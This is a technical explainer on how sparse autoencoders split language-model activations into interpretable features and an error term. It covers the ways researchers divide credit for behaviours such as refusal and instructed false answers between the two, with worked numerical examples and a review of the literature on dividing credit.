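# How much of a model's behaviour is carried by interpretable features, and how much by the unexplained error

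## How an activation is split into interpretable features and an error term

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute, in terms that a person can check. For large language models, one common method takes the numbers a model computes partway through its work and rewrites them as a sum of a few simpler patterns, each with a recognisable meaning, such as a place, a kind of bug in code, or a request for something dangerous. The sum almost never matches the original numbers exactly, and the later parts of the model receive the remainder along with the patterns. When a model refuses a request or gives a false answer, that behaviour may therefore depend partly on patterns that researchers can name and partly on the unexplained remainder.

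A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation, written h, which the next layer takes as input. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with nine billion parameters, h has 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually read h from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

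A single number in h rarely corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition, the subject of a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*: a network can represent more features than h has dimensions if the features have overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations in order to pull such directions apart. It has two steps. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes a strength fᵢ for every entry i in a large learned dictionary:

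fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by a learned direction dᵢ and adds up the results, together with a constant c:

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The sum ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h, and a feature is one direction dᵢ together with its strength fᵢ on a given input. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ that makes most strengths exactly zero. Later designs achieve sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest strengths. In each case, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant.

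Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. About 91 of these features are active on an average token. People, or another language model, name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most strongly active. The name is a hypothesis and can be wrong or too narrow.

The error term is what the reconstruction leaves out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as the activation minus the SAE's output, e = h − ĥ, from which it follows that

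h = ĥ + e

This identity is exact for every SAE, even one with random weights, because e is defined as the difference between h and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The term e is a list of the same length as h. It changes from token to token and has no dictionary entry or label. It may contain structure that the dictionary lacks as well as fitting error.

For example, suppose the activation has two numbers instead of 3,584, with h = (3.2, 4.0) and c = 0. If the encoder gives a strength of 5 to the direction (0.6, 0.8) and zero to every other direction, then ĥ = (3, 4) and e = (0.2, 0).

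A transcoder has an encoder and decoder similar to an SAE's, but it uses a layer's input (usually an MLP sublayer's) to predict that layer's output. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation. The transcoder's error term is the layer's true output minus the predicted output.

### Readouts

To attribute a behaviour to parts of h, researchers must first express the behaviour as a number, called the readout. Three kinds of readout recur in this literature.

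Next-token loss is the most general measure. It is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, and one extra bit means the model gave the correct token half as much probability on geometric average.

Researchers can measure refusal by counting refusals or by grading them. Khindkar and Povarova used a phrase-matching classifier to calculate the refusal rate and a language model to grade each answer's compliance from 0 to 5. When they removed 250 features that are more active on questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, the refusal rate on those questions fell from 100% to 35%, but the compliance score rose by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Many formal refusals had become deflections, which lacked the usual refusal phrases but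 still disclosed little. The test used at most 20 prompts per category, so the exact figures are rough, but whether those features look important clearly depends on the measure used.

For deception, a common readout is the difference between two answer scores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B-IT factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and measured

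M = logit(True) − logit(False)

A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A positive M means the model gives "True" the higher logit, and an intervention flips the answer when it changes the sign of M. M also captures shifts too small to change the answer, which a count of flipped answers would miss.

### Three runs of the model

Most experiments on features and error compare two of three runs. In the intact run, the model processes a text with h unchanged. In the reconstruction run, the researcher replaces h with ĥ at one layer, which removes e, and then runs the remaining layers. In the edited run, the researcher changes the strengths of chosen features and adds e back before running the later layers.

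Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did the reconstruction run at eight layers of Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta. The intact model's loss was 5.289 bits. Replacing h with ĥ raised it to 6.208 bits at layer 30, near the output, and to 15.718 bits at layer 4, not far below the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, a similar replacement raised the loss by only about 0.2 bits, and the choice of layer mattered far less. The losses are hard to compare with ordinary loss figures because they are smoothed by mixing the model's predictions evenly with a uniform guess. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept only the largest feature strengths at evaluation, a rule that some of these SAEs may not have been trained with. Some of the added loss may therefore come from this truncation and would be smaller with the SAE's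 own coding rule.

The edited run is the standard way to test a single feature. Templeton and colleagues describe it as follows: split the activation into reconstruction and error, clamp one feature to a chosen value inside the reconstruction, leave the error unchanged, and run the later layers on the total. With the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum natural strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. If fᵢ′ stands for the new strengths, the activation that the later layers receive is

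h′ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ′dᵢ + e = h + Σᵢ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

The right-hand side has no separate e term because h already includes e. A researcher can therefore compute h′ without computing e, as Tiwari and colleagues did by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from h for each feature they wanted to remove. Because e is the same vector in the intact and edited runs, comparing them measures the effect of the chosen features while e is present, but not the effect of e itself. Even if an edit set every feature in the dictionary to zero, the later layers would still receive c + e, which is (0.2, 0) in the two-number example.

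Some experiments edit the features without adding e back. They usually compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, so that the effect of losing e is not mistaken for an effect of the feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this baseline for that reason, and *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) adds a third condition, which removes an equal number of random features. Because e is missing from both sides of the comparison, it does not measure the effect of e. Khindkar and Povarova describe their ablation as encoding, zeroing and decoding, and mention no step that restores e. However, removing random features in the same way left refusal rates at their baseline, so the loss of e alone cannot explain the drop they found.

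Ablation is the general name for removing a component, and something has to take the component's place:

- Zero ablation replaces it with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the value that it took on another input.

The choice of ablation method can change the size of the measured effect. Each method can be applied to the error term e as well as to features. For example, the reconstruction run replaces the activation with its reconstruction, which is a zero ablation of e.

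### Measures of fit

Two numbers usually accompany an SAE. The first is L0, the average count of active features per token, which shows how sparse the description is. The other is variance explained,

1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. The fraction being subtracted is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always predicting the average. All three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% in the error term. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), the FVU for the small model Qwen3-1.7B ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 depending on the layer, with the best fit in the late layers.

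These percentages are not always directly comparable. Some publications do not subtract h̄. For example, the "explained variance" in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) is the recovered share of the activations' squared length, as the paper notes. The paper also found that, in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error, and it excluded such tokens from the score.

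A single dominant direction can distort the reported unexplained fraction of variance even more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined models in which one direction holds nearly all of the variance. The SAEs reproduced that direction almost perfectly and the rest much less well. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside it is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left unexplained 33.0% of the content-bearing variance outside the dominant direction.

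### From the size of the error to its effect

The fraction of variance an SAE explains doesn't determine how much of h's effect on a readout is due to ĥ and how much to e. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance need not account for 90% of the behaviour, because variance weights a direction by how much activations spread along it, while the effect on a readout depends on how strongly the later layers respond to that direction.

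In the two-number example, suppose that the later layers compute the readout 20h₁ − 15h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of h. The whole activation gives 64 − 60 = 4, the reconstruction gives 60 − 60 = 0, and the error term e gives 4. The squared length of e is only about 0.15% of that of h, yet e accounts for the entire readout.

Real models show similar mismatches between a component's size and its effect. Shi and colleagues recount a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the vectors for various concepts into a sparse component, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the sparse component with that of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5%. The split did not come from an SAE, the models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication, but the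 experiment separates size from effect quite cleanly.

Engels and colleagues cite a finding that the SAE error e raises the loss more than random changes of the same length. Follow-up work found no such gap when the error was compared with changes along the difference between two real activations. This suggests that later layers are generally sensitive to the directions in which real activations vary, and that e lies partly along those directions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the disturbance from ĥ through successive layers of Llama-3-8B. It grew sharply when it began early in the model and hardly at all when it began late.

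In the deception experiment, Tiwari and colleagues removed features that made up on average 5.7% of the activation's length, and removing sets of this kind flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. The SAE's normalised squared error at the same layer was 0.21. If this error was normalised by the squared length of the activation h, which fits the reported cosine similarity of 0.89 between h and its reconstruction ĥ, then the error term e was nearly half as long as h and about eight times as long as what they removed. They left e in place in every edited run.

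## What it means to assign a share of behaviour

Tiwari and colleagues might have found different flip rates if they had removed e before removing the same features. To turn such measurements into a share of behaviour, a researcher needs a full set of comparisons and a rule for choosing between them.

### Four runs

A two-way split has two parts: the features F, which supply the reconstruction ĥ, and the error E, which supplies e. Each part can be present or absent. Let r_F and r_E be the vectors that stand in for ĥ and e when those are absent. The later layers then receive one of four vectors:

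- both parts removed: r_F + r_E
- features only: ĥ + r_E
- error only: r_F + e
- both present: ĥ + e, which equals h

The value function v(S) gives the readout when only the parts in S are present. When the readout is a loss, we can define v(S) as the reduction in loss compared with the run that lacks both parts. Then v(∅) = 0, and a higher value means better prediction.

Suppose the loss is 11 with both parts removed, 3.5 with features only, 8 with error only and 3 in the intact model. The loss reductions are v(F) = 7.5, v(E) = 3 and v(FE) = 8. There are two obvious ways to say how much of the 8 belongs to the error:

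- Added first, the error contributes v(E) − v(∅) = 3, which is 3/8 or 38% of the total.
- Added last, it contributes v(FE) − v(F) = 0.5, which is 0.5/8 or 6%.

Adding a part last makes the same comparison as removing only that part from the intact activation. The features contribute 7.5 (94%) when added first and 5 (63%) when added last.

The gap between the two answers is the interaction,

I = v(FE) − v(F) − v(E) + v(∅)

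which is 8 − 7.5 − 3 + 0 = −2.5 here. For either part, the effect when added last equals the effect when added first plus I. The gap is therefore equally large for both parts, but it matters far more for the smaller one: the error's share changes by a factor of six and the features' share by a factor of 1.5. The parts in this example are substitutes, since each can do some of the other's work.

Now suppose the four losses are 11, 9, 11 and 3. The features alone reduce the loss by 2 and the error alone doesn't reduce it, but together they reduce it by 8. The two parts are complements, and the interaction is +6.

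| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, both removed | 11 | 11 |
| Loss, features only | 3.5 | 9 |
| Loss, error only | 8 | 11 |
| Loss, intact | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction in v | −2.5 | +6 |
| Features' share, added first | 94% | 25% |
| Features' share, added last | 63% | 100% |
| Error's share, added first | 38% | 0% |
| Error's share, added last | 6% | 75% |

The shares do not add up to 100% in any column. For the substitutes, the two effects sum to 10.5 out of 8 when each part is added first and to 5.5 out of 8 when each is added last. For the complements, the corresponding sums are 2 and 14. Statisticians have the same problem when they divide explained variance among the variables of a regression. *Relative Importance of Regressors in Linear Models* (Groemping, 2023), a software package manual, calls the two measures "first" and "last" and notes that neither has a meaningful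 sum.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought that cases like the complements had no answer. His 1974 article *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006) compared two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution fairly. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd.

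Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, is less pessimistic. Northcott defines the strength of a cause C as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a chosen alternative and W is everything else, held fixed. A cause then has as many strengths as there are choices of C₀ and W. In the complements example, the error's 0% and 75% are both correct: W lacks the features in one comparison and includes them in the other. A report of either number is informative if it names the comparison, and misleading if it calls the number the error's share without qualification.

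### What the usual measurements leave out

Engels and colleagues describe a common test of SAEs, loss recovered, which compares the reconstruction run with an ablated model. In the present notation it is v(F)/v(FE), the features' share when added first. For the substitutes it is 94%, and the other 6% is the error's share when added last. Loss recovered does not use the run with error only. If that run had a loss of 10.5 instead of 8, loss recovered would still be 94%, but the interaction would be zero and the error's share would be 6% whether it was added first or last. Loss recovered can therefore be the same whether the error term does little or does a good deal that the features can also do.

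Engels and colleagues also split the error e at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into the part that a linear function of the activation can predict and the part that it cannot, and added each back to the reconstruction separately. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size. These too are effects of adding error when the features are already present.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measures both kinds of effect for SAE features, under the names necessity and sufficiency. The necessity test removes a relation's features from inputs that express the relation, and the sufficiency test injects those features into neutral inputs. Both tests measure the score of a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, rather than the model's own answer. They also use different inputs, so the difference between their results is not a pure interaction in the sense defined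 above.

A share can be negative. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstruction gives a lower loss than the original activation. If the features-only loss in the substitutes example were 2.8, for instance, v(F) would be 8.2, loss recovered would exceed 100%, and the error's share when added last would be about −3%. To find the reason, the study split the error into components along and perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction. Adding the perpendicular component back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33. That component therefore affects the model's output, but it lowers the error's share because it raises the loss.

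Every share also depends on r_F and r_E. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey of methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs, point out that v(S) is not defined until someone decides what it means for an input to be absent. In their example, a linear model has a person's sex among its inputs. If zero stands for absence, being male receives a credit of 0 when the data code men as 0 and −10 when they code men as 1, although the model and the person are the same.

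Activations have the same problem, because a vector of zeros is not a neutral input to the later layers. Suppose the loss with both parts removed falls from 11 to 6 when r_F is changed, for example to the average reconstruction. The features-only loss is still 3.5 and the intact loss is still 3, so removing the error raises the loss by 0.5 as before, but the total to be divided is now 3 instead of 8. Loss recovered falls from 94% to 83%, and the error's share when added last rises from 6% to 17%. All four runs must use the same r_F and r_E, or the interaction will include the difference between two definitions of absence.

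### Predicting a readout and changing it

The four runs show what happens when a researcher intervenes on the activation. A researcher can also record ĥ, e and the readout on many inputs without intervening, and measure how well each part predicts the readout. The value function is then R², the fraction of the readout's variance that the parts in S explain. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes R² as the typical choice for linear regression, where it satisfies v(∅) = 0.

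A variable can have a predictive share of a model's behaviour even when its interventional share is zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health records of 25,535 people. They then asked how much of the model's predictions to credit to body mass index. Its interventional share is zero because the model does not use it, but its predictive share is nonzero because it is correlated with waist circumference and other variables that the model does use. Similarly, an error term in a model's activations that has no effect on refusals can still have a predictive share of them if it is correlated with a feature that does affect them.

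Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and predictive credit depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, loan applicants could lower their predicted risk of default by setting their highest-ranked attributes to the average. The risk fell much more when attributes were ranked by interventional credit than by predictive credit. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. A sparse model had picked some genes out of correlated groups and ignored others, and ranking by predictive credit recovered more of the 40. Researchers in this literature usually want to know what the language model itself uses, which calls for interventional credit. Predictive credit suits someone who wants to build a detector for refusals or lies and does not mind whether it relies on causes or by-products.

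The truth experiment of Tiwari and colleagues used a probe trained to predict from the activation whether the model would answer "True" or "False". Of the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe's direction, only 2 were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Part of the gap in flipped answers arises because the probe's list ignored how strongly each feature is active on real inputs. Removing features selected with activity taken into account flipped 17.6%.

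Variance shares can also mislead about interventions when effects are additive. In Northcott's invented table of plant heights, fertiliser accounts for 5,400 units of the sum of squares and breed for 150. But a farmer choosing between a slightly better mixture of fertilisers and the best breed for the whole field would gain 3 units of height from the fertiliser or 5 from the breed. Fertiliser's variance share reflects how widely fertiliser quality varies across the field, which may differ from the change the farmer can make. Lewontin similarly points out that the share of variance due to genes in a population depends on which environments are common, and vice versa. Predictive shares for features and error likewise depend on which texts the researcher samples.

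### Two sources of ambiguity

Correlation between the parts makes predictive shares ambiguous even when the readout is as simple as possible. Take a linear readout,

y = w·ĥ + w·e = a + b

where a is the features' contribution and b is the error's. Across inputs,

Var(y) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b)

The last term, 2Cov(a, b), belongs to neither part. Suppose Var(a) = 4, Var(b) = 1 and Cov(a, b) = 1, so that Var(y) = 7. The features' own variance is 57% of the total and the error's is 14%. The remaining 29% comes from the tendency of the two contributions to rise and fall together. With R² as the value function, a alone explains 25/28, or 89%, of the variance, and b alone explains 4/7, or 57%, because b also carries information about a. The error's predictive share is therefore 57% if the error is added first and 11% if it is added last. If the covariance were −1, Var(y) would be 3, which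 is less than Var(a).

The definition e = h − ĥ allows such a covariance. For example, if an SAE recovered only 90% of every feature's true strength, its error would point in the same direction as its features and grow with them.

Interventions on the same readout give no trouble. Let v(S) be the value of y when only the parts in S are present. Then

I = w·[(ĥ + e) − (ĥ + r_E) − (r_F + e) + (r_F + r_E)] = 0

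on every input, however strongly a and b are correlated. Replacing e with r_E changes y by w·(r_E − e) whether or not the features are there. Added first and added last give the same effect, and the effects of the two parts sum exactly to the joint effect.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that the separate effects of a set of features add up to their joint effect if the readout is a linear function of the activation plus a constant over all the activations tested. Real readouts depart from this condition, and Ma, Mei and Sala found interactions between features in all 57 settings tested, though many of the interactions were small.

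In the reverse case, the parts are uncorrelated and the readout is nonlinear. Let y = a × b, where a and b are independent, so their covariance is zero, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Take an input with a = b = 1, and set a part to 0 when it is absent. Then v(∅), v(F) and v(E) are all 0, while v(FE) is 1, so whichever part is added last contributes the whole output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same product to show how much attribution depends on the reference point. Standard methods give each factor half of the credit when the reference point is (0, 0), but give all of it to the second factor when the reference point is (1, 0), because only that factor changes.

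Predictive shares do no better on this readout. Knowing a alone explains one third of the variance of y, knowing b alone explains another third, and the last third requires both. An interaction between predictive values can therefore come from correlation or nonlinearity, whereas an interaction between interventional effects requires nonlinearity. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes a similar distinction, attributing what an additive split misses to dependence between the inputs for predictive values and to interactions in the model for interventional ones. The product example suggests, however, that the model's interactions also contribute for predictive values.

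The two sources can also combine, and with a loss they often will. Keep the linear readout y = a + b, but score it with the squared loss (t − y)², where t is a target. Let a and b both average zero, and let absence again mean 0. Multiplying out the four average losses cancels every term that contains t and leaves an interaction in v of

I = −2 Cov(a, b)

The readout alone produces no interaction between the parts, and the average loss would have none either if the parts were uncorrelated. When the loss is curved, positively correlated parts behave like substitutes. Language models use a different loss, but it is also curved. The −2.5 in the substitutes example could therefore come from correlated contributions to the same prediction or from a nonlinear response in the layers above h. Measuring a difference between two logits avoids the curvature of the loss but not the nonlinearity of the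 layers.

### What to demand of a split

Measurement alone does not determine each part's share of the behaviour, so researchers have listed properties that a rule for dividing credit should have. Three of these matter most when dividing credit between features and error.

- **The shares sum to the total.** With a total loss reduction of 8, the two parts' credits should come to 8.
- **An inert part gets no credit.** If adding the error never changes v, whether or not the features are present, its share should be zero. The error in the complements example does not qualify, because it reduces the loss by 6 once the features are there.
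- **Bookkeeping makes no difference.** Renaming the parts should not alter their shares, and neither should subdividing one of them. An SAE's features can count as one part, as several topics or as 16,000 separate parts, and the error's share should be the same each time.

The last demand is easy to violate. Suppose a rule divides the jointly produced 6 in the complements example equally among the parts needed to produce it. If the features count as one part, the error gets 3 of the total of 8, or 38%. If someone splits the features into two groups, and both groups are needed along with the error to produce the 6, the error gets 2, or 25%, even though the model hasn't changed.

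"Inert" can also mean two things. Chen, Covert and colleagues distinguish a part that never changes v from a part that the model never uses. The two are the same for interventional values but not for predictive ones. Under predictive values, body mass index received credit even though the model ignored it.

*High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) adds two requirements for regression. No variable's importance should be negative, and a group of variables uncorrelated with all the others should receive exactly the variance it explains by itself. Non-negative shares are reasonable for R², because adding a variable to a regression and refitting it cannot reduce the variance explained. They are a poor fit for interventions on a finished model, where including a part can make the loss worse, as with *ScopeSAE*.

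Measuring each part's share by adding it first, or by adding it last, meets two of the three main demands. A part with no effect gets no share, and the error's share doesn't depend on how finely the features are divided. But the shares need not sum to the total. Shapley values fix this by averaging each part's contribution over the orders in which parts can be added. Commonality analysis instead reports the shared variance as a separate quantity, without dividing it among the parts.

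There may be no rule for assigning shares that meets every reasonable demand. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of crediting a prediction to its inputs can satisfy even a small set of plausible requirements at once. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six such methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

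## What the error term contains

Rules for dividing credit treat the error term e as one part. But e can have several origins, which differ in whether a larger or better-trained SAE would remove them. Engels and colleagues describe these origins with a simple model of the activation. Suppose that h is a sum of n true features, few of them active at once, plus a dense remainder that no small set of directions can capture:

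h = (s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ) + dense(h)

Here yᵢ is the direction of feature i and sᵢ is its strength. Suppose also that the SAE learns only the m most common features, and learns them imperfectly, as directions ŷᵢ with strengths ŝᵢ. Leaving out the constant c, the error is then

e = (sₘ₊₁yₘ₊₁ + … + sₙyₙ) + dense(h) + introduced(h)

where introduced(h) = (s₁y₁ − ŝ₁ŷ₁) + … + (sₘyₘ − ŝₘŷₘ).

The first bracket in e contains the features that the SAE has not learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary might include the rest. The dense term could be noise or structure that isn't a sum of a few directions, and a sparse SAE cannot reproduce it at any size. The introduced term is the error the SAE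 adds when it gets the strengths or directions of learned features wrong.

Nobody can observe these three terms separately in a real model, because the true features are unknown. Engels and colleagues instead measured how well a linear function of h predicts e. They call the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

### Predicting the error from the activation

They tested 329 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, most of them from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and scored it on the rest.

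The first regression predicts the squared length of the error:

‖e‖² ≈ a·h + a₀

Engels and colleagues report an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. The second regression predicts the whole error vector:

e ≈ Bh + b₀

Here B is a matrix. The R², averaged over the entries of e, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features per token.

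The squared length of e can be a linear function of h if e consists of unlearned features with perpendicular directions, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. For example, if two features with unit directions y₁ and y₂ are present with strengths 3 and 2, the squared length of e is 9 + 4 = 13. The vector a = 3y₁ + 2y₂ also gives a·h = 13, and it gives the right answer when only one of the two is present. A linearly predictable squared length is therefore a sign that e is a sparse sum of features. Linear prediction works almost perfectly for the squared length of h itself, and clearly worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

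Simpler explanations don't account for the result at most layers, where h predicted the length of the error much better than the token's identity, the number of active features, the length of h or the model's loss did. In the first few layers, the token's identity predicted it better than h did.

The two parts of the error respond differently to a wider dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation variance as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. The linear error shrank. At other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, but few SAEs were available there. For layer 20, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total unexplained fraction as

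FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of dictionary features)^(−0.317)

This comes to about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and it would never fall below 18.6%. That floor is extrapolated from existing SAEs and is unproven. It is higher than the nonlinear error, so if the fit is right, some linear error would remain in even the largest dictionary. Engels and colleagues attribute this remaining error to the dense term.

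A larger SAE tends to fail on the same tokens as a smaller one. Multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts the larger SAE's squared error well. A larger SAE may therefore not help much in evaluating a behaviour that depends on those tokens.

To see whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The errors came from an SAE with 16,000 features, for which the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. Features from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by whether a language model could predict where a feature is active from its description. Both gaps favour the view that unlearned features are concentrated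 in the linear error, but they are modest.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ less in their effect on the model. As noted earlier, each repaired the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps repaired slightly more than its share. An analysis of behaviour therefore cannot treat the nonlinear error as harmless noise.

More evidence for unlearned features comes from SAEs trained on a narrower range of text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, and their error was less linearly predictable. Both results would be expected if general-purpose dictionaries have no room for many medical features. The two groups of SAEs were also trained differently in other ways, so the text may not account for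 the whole difference.

Engels and colleagues propose, roughly, that linear error consists of unlearned features plus the dense term, and that nonlinear error consists of the SAE's own mistakes. They tested this on artificial activations, using an SAE's reconstructions as inputs so that the true features were known, and hiding some of the dictionary. They added noise to the input to represent the dense term and to the output to represent introduced error. Their estimates of the two terms correlated with the amounts of added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead, even without any noise.

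There are two other reasons to doubt the simple equation. First, an SAE that makes every feature 10% too weak introduces an error proportional to its reconstruction, and a linear function of h can predict much of that error. Second, Engels and colleagues searched for better feature strengths for each activation while keeping the SAE's directions and number of active features fixed. This lowered the total unexplained fraction by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. If the nonlinear error is mainly the SAE's own mistake, it must come mostly from the learned directions or the sparsity limit rather than from poor encoding. Computation spread over several layers may also contribute, though reconstructions of the preceding components predicted only 6 to 10% of the total error.

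### Why the reconstruction and the error are dependent

The SAE computes the reconstruction ĥ from the activation h, and the error e is the remainder, h − ĥ. Both are functions of h, so they are in general statistically dependent, but how strongly they are correlated depends on how the SAE was fitted.

In ordinary least-squares regression, by contrast, the coefficients minimize squared error alone. If the residual were correlated with a predictor, changing that predictor's coefficient would reduce the error further. At the minimum, the residual is therefore uncorrelated with every predictor, and also with the fitted value, which is a weighted sum of the predictors. If ĥ and e were uncorrelated in this way, the term 2Cov(a, b) in the variance of a linear readout would be zero, and each part would have an unambiguous share of the variance.

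A penalty on feature strengths breaks this property. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate the effect, called shrinkage, with a single feature of true strength 1. With λ = 1, training minimizes

(1 − f)² + f

which is smallest at f = 1/2. The SAE could have reconstructed the activation perfectly but returns half of it, and the other half becomes error in the same direction.

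Suppose that this feature is present on 10% of tokens, and that the readout is the activation's component along the feature's direction. The reconstruction and the error each contribute 0.5 on tokens with the feature and nothing on the others. The readout's variance is 0.09, of which 25% is the variance of the reconstruction, 25% is the variance of the error, and 50% is the covariance term. The reconstruction and the error are perfectly correlated, even though the error contains only a feature that the dictionary already has.

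The same effect appears in a full SAE. For the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, setting the derivative with respect to a decoder direction dᵢ to zero gives

E[fᵢe] = (λ/2) E[fᵢ] dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖

where E[·] is the average over training tokens. The average of e itself is zero at the minimum, because the constant c is free to vary, so the left-hand side is the covariance between the feature's strength and the error. It points along the feature's own direction and grows with the penalty. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, which corresponds to λ = 0. Once fully trained, its error should therefore be uncorrelated with every feature, as in least squares, apart from the influence of any auxiliary training terms. The same holds for JumpReLU SAEs such as those in Gemma Scope, whose penalty counts active features without regard to their strength.

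Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with the ratio

γ = E‖ĥ‖² / E[ĥ·h]

A researcher would have to multiply the reconstruction by 1/γ to minimize its squared error, so γ < 1 indicates shrinkage. Substituting h = ĥ + e and rearranging gives

E[ĥ·e] = (1/γ − 1) E‖ĥ‖²

so γ also measures the overlap between reconstruction and error. For SAEs trained on models of board games, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports values of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. The overlap is then about 2% of the reconstruction's squared length for chess and 25% for Othello. O'Neill and colleagues found values close to 1 for both their own SAEs and Gemma Scope.

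Engels and colleagues observed that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this need not mean shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect reconstruction has a smaller average squared length than its input even when γ = 1, meaning there is no shrinkage. A reconstruction with 90% of the length has 81% of the squared length, and an error uncorrelated with the reconstruction can account for the other 19%. Shrinkage also doesn't fully explain the linear error. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and h was about 0.5, whereas it would be near 1 if the prediction only undid shrinkage.

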